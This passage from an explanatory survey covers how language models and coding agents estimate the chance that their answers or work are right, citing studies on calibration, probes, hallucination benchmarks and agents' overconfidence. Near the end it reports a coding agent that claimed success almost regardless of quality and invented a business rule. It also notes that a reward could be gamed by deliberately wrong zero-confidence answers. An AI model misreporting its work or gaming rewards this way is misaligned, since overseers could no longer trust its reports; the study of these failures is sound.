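Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this simple correction, temperature scaling, on the image classifiers of the time. On photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer network. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%, while a more flexible correction with thousands of constants overfitted the past cases and raised it from 16.5% to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration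 of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated.

For yes-or-no predictions, temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. Neither method can then improve the ranking, for the same reason as with the coding agent's reviewers: a rising curve keeps every pair in order. (A negative $a$ would reverse every pair, which helps only if the original ranking was worse than chance.)

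Temperature scaling never changes an image's top class, but with more than two classes it can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has a single serious rival one logit below the top class, and another has nine rivals four logits below. At $T = 1$, the first image has a confidence of 0.73 and the second 0.86, but at $T = 2$ these become 0.62 and 0.45. The method sets $T$ to fit the probabilities, so any improvement in ranking would be accidental. To separate successes from failures better, a system needs new information about each case.

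### What distribution shift does

Guo and colleagues assumed that past and new cases come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the fitted constants may be wrong. For instance, a temperature chosen on easy questions can leave a model overconfident on hard ones.

Activation classifiers, or probes, have many more fitted constants, so their performance can drop more when the test data differs from the training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes on data increasingly different from the test data. Their score is 1 for a perfect ordering of answers by quality and 0 for chance. With Llama-3.1-8B and short answers, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when trained on data like the test set, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on one dataset from a different task. The probability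 of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, but the answer's probability was no better than chance.

New probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness had changed. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. When a language model graded the short answers, the same probe scored 0.45 on the different-task test instead of 0.32.

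Probes hold up better under milder shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of errors in matching items within a prompt, froze a probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models under each change. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics.

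Methods that need no labelled data can also fail on unfamiliar questions. The forecasting model's stated probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on its usual test but 0.59 on questions from Al Jazeera, where its ECE rose to 0.178. The probe's ECE also rose, to 0.140. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of agreement between samples and measured an ECE of 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. That version averaged the stated confidences of the samples that agreed, so the increase may come from either the agreement or the stated confidences.

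P(True) is weak on unfamiliar questions because they are unfamiliar to the checker too. Ensembles are meant to help because their members can disagree where the training data doesn't constrain their predictions, but the members may also make the same wrong extrapolation.

### Ratings of effort

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether asking models about something other than confidence would get more useful answers. After each task, the model rated its effort, understanding, ability and other factors from 1 to 10, and gave its confidence last. The study covered 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and social reasoning. The 12 models were GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. To predict success from effort, the researchers reversed the effort ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

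On the hard tasks, the calibration part of the Brier score averaged 0.042 for effort and 0.202 for confidence across the 12 models. On the standard tasks, it averaged 0.018 and 0.059. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy on the hard tasks by an average of 42 percentage points, while the effort forecast exceeded it by 13. One exception was Claude, whose calibration error on standard tasks was 0.041 for effort and only 0.007 for confidence.

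An effort rating is not a probability, and a 5 out of 10 does not imply even odds of success, so part of effort's advantage in these calibration figures may come from how the reversed scale happens to line up with accuracy. Effort also separated successes from failures more sharply than confidence did, which is better evidence because no relabelling of the confidence ratings could match it. On hard tasks, effort's resolution (the reduction in Brier score that comes from telling cases apart) averaged 0.046, against 0.020 for confidence. Effort did best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence more often did best on factual recall.

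### Cost, access and performance

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.57 on short answers, about 0 on long ones (Stacey and colleagues, Llama) |
| Stated confidence | Text | A short reply | Brier score 0.171 (Ghosh and colleagues) |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short check | ECE 0.06 to 0.34, depending on the model (*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*) |
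| Agreement | Text; some versions use token probabilities | Several more answers | Brier score 0.147 (Ghosh and colleagues) |
| Ensemble | Weights and training | Several trained models | High cost in the survey by Ou and colleagues |
| Activation classifier | Hidden states and labelled answers | Almost none after training | Brier score 0.152 (Ghosh and colleagues) |

The three Brier scores are the only figures in the table that come from the same questions. There were 842 questions, and the models answered 28% of them correctly. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.033, and agreement had the highest, at 0.068. But after recalibration, stated confidence mostly stayed close to the overall success rate regardless of the question. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, which more than made up for its worse calibration. The probe was trained to predict disagreement among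 samples, so one trained directly on correctness might have done better.

Sampling also does best in broader tests. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and the two best overall measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another. However, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy takes 6 times as much computation as stated confidence with five samples and 11 times as much with ten. On long open-ended answers about images, sampling methods ranked cases best, stated confidence was near chance, and P(True) was the alternative that needed less computation than sampling.

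The ranking of methods varies with the task and the measure, so choosing one requires testing it on the intended work. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, but stated confidence had the better risk-coverage curve, and the differences were within the margin of error. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on medical diagnosis. Some methods that rely on the model's own statements did best on two datasets of consultations but did much worse than token probabilities and agreement on cases from licensing exams. Only 11 of the 27 methods would work with a service that returns only text.

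## Whether language models know when their answers are right

Much of the work on this question builds on experiments at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied four base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

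A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to compare the options. For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then used P(True), described earlier, to check it. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were correct far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. Models of every size had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when a large model had written them than when a small model had, probably because a large model's mistakes are more plausible.

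P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it writes anything, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. To produce this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that were correct. They tested the 52-billion-parameter version on tasks it had not been trained on, and trained another version on four of the five tasks, leaving out the mathematical word problems.

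| Task | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability to rank questions partly transferred from trivia to the other tasks, but calibration often did not. On story completion, the trivia-trained estimates were uniformly low and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that reporting 50% every time would have scored.

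The estimates also responded to information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

### Confidence on questions that earlier models failed

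*Humanity's Last Exam* contains much harder questions, and evaluators prompt models to state a confidence with each answer. At its launch in 2025, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 on a 100-point scale. On 24 November 2026, the top-ranked model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second-ranked model had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20.

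The leader's lower error seems to come mainly from getting more questions right rather than from reporting lower confidence. If a model reported the same confidence on every question, its error would equal the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. Under that assumption, the launch figures correspond to a reported confidence of about 90%, the current leader's to 94%, and the second model's to 66%. These are rough equivalents, since real reports vary from question to question.

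The organisers' choice of questions also inflated the launch errors, as in the earlier example of a filtered test. They sent an exact-answer question to human reviewers only if several frontier models had failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. The effect should be smaller for newer models, which were not used in the filtering.

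Comparing two models of similar accuracy removes much of this problem, since the filter and any errors in the answer key affect both. The second and third models on the leaderboard differ in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Two other models, with accuracies of 20.3% and 19.4%, have errors of 34 and 65. Models that answer these questions about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they judge their answers.

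### Declining to answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* gives no credit for "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores a refusal higher than an error. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal or a partly correct answer earns nothing.

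The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it did not get fully right. If $A$ is accuracy and $h$ is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up $h(1-A)$ of all questions, so the overall score is

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \bigl[A - h(1-A)\bigr].$$

GPT-5.5, for example, has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, so about 37% of all its responses are wrong (0.86 × 43), and its index is 57 − 37, or about 20.

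When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By 1 November 2026, the leaders on version 1.1 were Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so an easier test can't explain the rise. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its accuracy and score together imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but leads because it makes far fewer errors.

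A model can have a low hallucination rate without being able to tell what it knows. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 80 at random. It will get about 6 right and 14 wrong, so its hallucination rate falls from 100% to about 15%, and even its index improves from −40 to −8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth at launch. In the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on the index.

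The launch results for Claude 4.5 Haiku are hard to interpret. Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% and 81%. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were right. Haiku probably knew fewer of the facts, so it may have been good at choosing which questions to answer, but checking this would require making it answer the ones it declined.

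Carbon's result is better evidence. By the same calculation, about 93% of its answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 93% of the whole test correctly, far more than the 68% that the most accurate model got right. Carbon must therefore have some way of picking out the questions it can answer.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Models often answer when they should decline, even when explicitly told to do so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates. The paper offers separate explanations for how such errors arise in a base model and why they survive later training.

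A base model learns to match the distribution of its training text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items seen exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier, simpler version of this result.

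A base model can make these errors even when its probabilities are accurate. For a birthday it has never seen, it can do no better than give each day a probability of about 1/365, so any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. "Calibrated" in the 2023 title refers to these probabilities over text, not to the confidence a model states about an answer. The bound doesn't apply to every possible model. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no such errors, though it is useless as a model of language.

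Later training could teach a model to decline in these cases, but the usual grading favors guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth gives some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a decent answer that contains a falsehood.

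The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, as in AA-Omniscience, and 9 points at 90%. At 75% it costs 3 points, although the paper gives 2, which does not match its own formula. By varying the threshold, an evaluator can check whether a model declines when it should, without asking it for a number.

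Changing the grading may not be enough. The proof identifies the best strategy for a test, but it does not show that tests cause models to guess. Developers don't have to use a public benchmark's scoring rule as their training reward, so the argument depends on how strongly leaderboards influence training. A penalty also can't give a model information it lacks. If a model is 40% confident in every answer, a threshold of 50% will make it decline everything, including the 40% it would have got right.

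The paper lists other limits. The right penalty depends on the harm an error would cause, which varies between users. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" puts a small slip in the same category as a dangerous falsehood. It also works better for a single factual question than for a biography containing dozens of claims.

### What training does to calibration

Many assistants are trained on people's judgements of their answers, and this preference training can damage calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in a preference-trained version of their own model. However, a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations, which suggests that the training had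 mostly made the probabilities too extreme. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature scaling could not repair.

More recent reasoning models often train on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested what this does to confidence and proposed an alternative called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

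$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

As with the Brier score alone, the best report for any given answer is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model maximizes it by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

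The separate reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Even with this reward, replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one could make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

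Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. They tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
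|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score on HotpotQA both equalled its error rate of 0.37. A model that reported 100% confidence on every question would get exactly these figures. ECE was lower than before training only because the model got more questions right. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose. This supports the claim that right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence, although the training never asked the model to report its confidence, so it had no chance to learn how.

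RLCR raised AUROC and lowered ECE, so it did more than rescale the confidence reports. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before reporting its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

The method still leaves large calibration errors on unfamiliar questions, with an average ECE of 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, a separate classifier also ranked answers better than plain RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The main results come from one fairly small model, so they do not show how much the reward would help a frontier system.

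### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model might estimate its chance of success from information about itself, or it might just recognise that a question is hard. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which exam questions a pupil will miss without access to the pupil's thoughts. Researchers try to distinguish the two by testing whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can predict it. If it does, it may have useful information about itself that an outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

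Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects more than the question's difficulty. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, which difficulty alone would not explain, so the estimates contained a little information specific to each model.

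They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, while A predicted B's with an AUROC of 0.846. Both models predicted A's successes with an AUROC of 0.863.

Later work with larger models found no clear advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B trained to predict Llama's correctness. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about as well as either model.

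When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged the correctness of both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A stronger model can often check an answer by working out the right one, which requires no information about the model that wrote it.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models in the study, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal in one model's hidden states that predicts its success will therefore usually predict another model's too.

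Researchers trained activation classifiers on all the questions, then scored them separately on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Classifiers that read a model's own hidden states had no clear advantage on the full tests. On the questions where only one model was right, they had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but none in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that models differ in which facts they successfully retrieve.

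The 5% advantage may overstate how much self-knowledge the model has. On the disagreements, any signal about the outside model's own success is misleading, which puts the outside model at a disadvantage. The result still supports some self-knowledge, because this disadvantage exists only if the outside model's hidden states contain private information about that model. A classifier's success also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information in its hidden states when it states a confidence.

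Studies of whether models can predict or explain their own behaviour also disagree. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's response, and each did as well on the other model as on itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from another family of models that had given the same answer. A model could explain its answer accurately and still be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

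A predictor trained on a good record of a model's past results may be more useful than the model's own confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B model on the successes and failures of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model each, which suggests that much of what makes a question hard is common to many models. At a risk of 5%, it allowed 30% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence. It transferred less well to a new dataset, where it needed recalibration on 5% of the new cases to match the calibration of a predictor trained on that dataset.

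## Whether agents can predict success on long tasks

A model answering a question produces one answer, but an agent on a long task reads files, runs commands and revises its plan, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Its estimate of success has to cover work it hasn't done yet, including mistakes it may or may not notice and repair. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where success means passing automatic tests.

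### Forecasts before short coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with single-step tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in one attempt. The prompt warned that taking on a task and failing would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have used it to solve such a short task before giving its estimate.

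Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them, but within the Llama and GPT families, the more capable models were no better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Their AUROC, which measures the quality of the ranking, also seemed to improve, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

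### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, learned the result, and gained a dollar for success or lost one for failure. All earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt.

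The researchers collected 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Each sequence had nine tasks, each from either group, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. The researchers used each pattern once, with randomly drawn tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly altered set. Half the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, regardless of what came before. Accepting every contract or declining every contract earned nothing on average, while perfect predictions would have earned 50 cents a contract. Leaving out tasks of medium difficulty probably made solvable and unsolvable tasks easier to tell apart than they would be in real jobs.

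By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make more money, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident. After eight contracts, they all still predicted success more than half the time on average, although they were prompted to treat each accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

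Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at ranking the contracts. This is possible because the average profit per contract depends on where the model draws the line:

$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable contracts accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable contracts accepted}).$$

The same ability to rank contracts can produce different earnings, depending on how many contracts a model accepts. Suppose a model accepts 99% of the solvable contracts and 93% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 3 cents a contract. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents a contract.

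### Sensible choices from inflated estimates

A model can choose badly because its probabilities are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by $w$, its winnings so far, and found the confidence threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. These thresholds predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

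The thresholds also reveal how much each model values money. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so if $u(w)$ is the value of having winnings $w$,

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Rearranging gives the value of the next dollar relative to the last one:

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}.$$

A model that maximizes average profit has a threshold of 50%. For a model with a threshold of 70%, a dollar it might win is worth only three sevenths as much as a dollar it might lose. All the tested models gave possible losses more weight than possible gains, which economists call risk aversion.

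A model with a 70% threshold acts sensibly when it accepts a contract it gives an 80% chance of success, but it will make no money on such contracts if only half of them succeed. Barkan and colleagues call the models approximately rational because their decisions followed from their estimates, even though the estimates were too high. Many estimates probably lay just above the threshold, so a modest fall in stated confidence could cause a large fall in acceptances.

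The evidence for rationality is a little weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues also report that the value each model placed on money always rose with its winnings, as it should for a rational agent. But the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 100%, so the evidence for rationality comes from how well the thresholds predicted decisions. Each model also wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so the estimate may have influenced the decision. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, described earlier, were much less consistent when they reported a number in one format and decided whether to answer in another.

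### Estimates while the work is under way

To study longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one because of a technical problem. In each task, an agent fixes a reported fault in a real software project. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their work. The test covered five OpenAI and five Claude models, some with hidden reasoning turned on.

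All ten models were overconfident throughout. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four models, all from OpenAI.

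The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would later solve. Then their confidence slowly rose on the failing tasks too, and AUROC fell below its starting point. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and ranking.

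Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates moved in the opposite direction in a different set-up. Their agents worked on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. A separate copy of the same model reviewed the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Between the 25% and 75% marks, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 17% estimate was too low, because Opus succeeded on 27% of the tasks.

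This growing doubt was a poor predictor of which attempts would fail. The average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout. Between the first and last checks, Opus's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, GPT's stayed at about 0.53, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Anyone using GPT's or Opus's estimates at the 75% mark to stop attempts that were going to fail would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed almost as often.

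The difference between the two studies may come from the models or from who did the judging. In Barkan and colleagues' test, the agent rated its own work as it went. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of the agent do the rating, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, which may have made it more likely to report some. Neither study varied who did the judging.

### Before the work and after it

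The estimates made before and after the attempt cover the same 100 tasks. In a second kind of review after the attempt, the reviewer was told to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
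| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100 tasks. Agents were also much more likely to be overconfident about failed work than underconfident about successful work. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed work put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful work put it below 30%.

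The finding about ranking is more surprising but much less certain. All three models ranked attempts slightly better before the work than after it, when they could read the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the reviewer more confident. For a task that added a dark-mode option to a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the agent might get the exact name of a setting wrong. After reading a tidy-looking solution, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

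With so few successes, though, the intervals are very wide. For Opus, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. None of the three differences is statistically significant on its own. If reading the code made no difference, the earlier estimate would still come out ahead in all three comparisons about one time in eight, and more often if the models tend to fail on the same tasks.

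Models' overconfidence when reviewing code can't come mainly from favouring their own work. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's code on 25 tasks, and both models were overconfident about both sets of code. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three of its methods. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action once they have committed to it. That tendency may contribute, but it can't explain why Gemini's confidence averaged 99% before any work had begun.

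### What looking for bugs adds

The bug-finding prompt lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one case, an agent tried to fix a book-search tool by adding one field to a list. The ordinary reviewer judged the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs correctly pointed out that another part of the program would still drop the field, and gave it a 25% chance.

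However, a lower average doesn't prove that the reviewer usually finds a problem. When most work fails, subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has learned nothing about any particular job. The prompt adds information only if it lowers estimates for bad work more than for good work. Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop for both kinds of work.

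| Model | Average drop on successful work | Average drop on failed work | Extra drop on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 8 points |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the reviewer's estimates of success. Platt scaling, the two-constant correction described earlier, improved GPT's calibration far more. For Gemini and Opus, the prompt seems to have helped the reviewer find real evidence, and AUROC rose for both, but these differences could be chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-finding review cost 52 cents a task instead of 23. Unlike Platt scaling, it needs no record of past jobs with known results, so an owner can use it on the first job.

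The prompt also reduced misleading agreement among the three models. Before the attempts, they agreed on whether the work would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. An owner who polled several models before starting would have gained little from their agreement.

### Work that no test checks

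Agents may find it easier to judge their own success in programming, since they see an error message when their code breaks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in business-management software, which rejected badly formed requests but accepted poor decisions and breaches of policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. In one case it invented a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be kept in the fridge, and wrote working code based on it.

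The paper suggests that training on code teaches an agent to treat a program that runs as a task that succeeded. It doesn't test this interpretation by changing the training. If it is right, the agent's confidence may be a well-founded estimate of whether the code will run, but that isn't what the business wanted to know.

Data analysis has no simple test of success either, but researchers can check whether repeating an analysis leads to the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gave a supervising agent the code and conclusion of an analysis and asked it how many of 100 repeats, each with slightly different reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. The rank correlation between the agent's answers and the actual repeats was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it didn't, so the estimates were less useful when an analyst most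 needs a warning.

### Training an agent on how its attempts end

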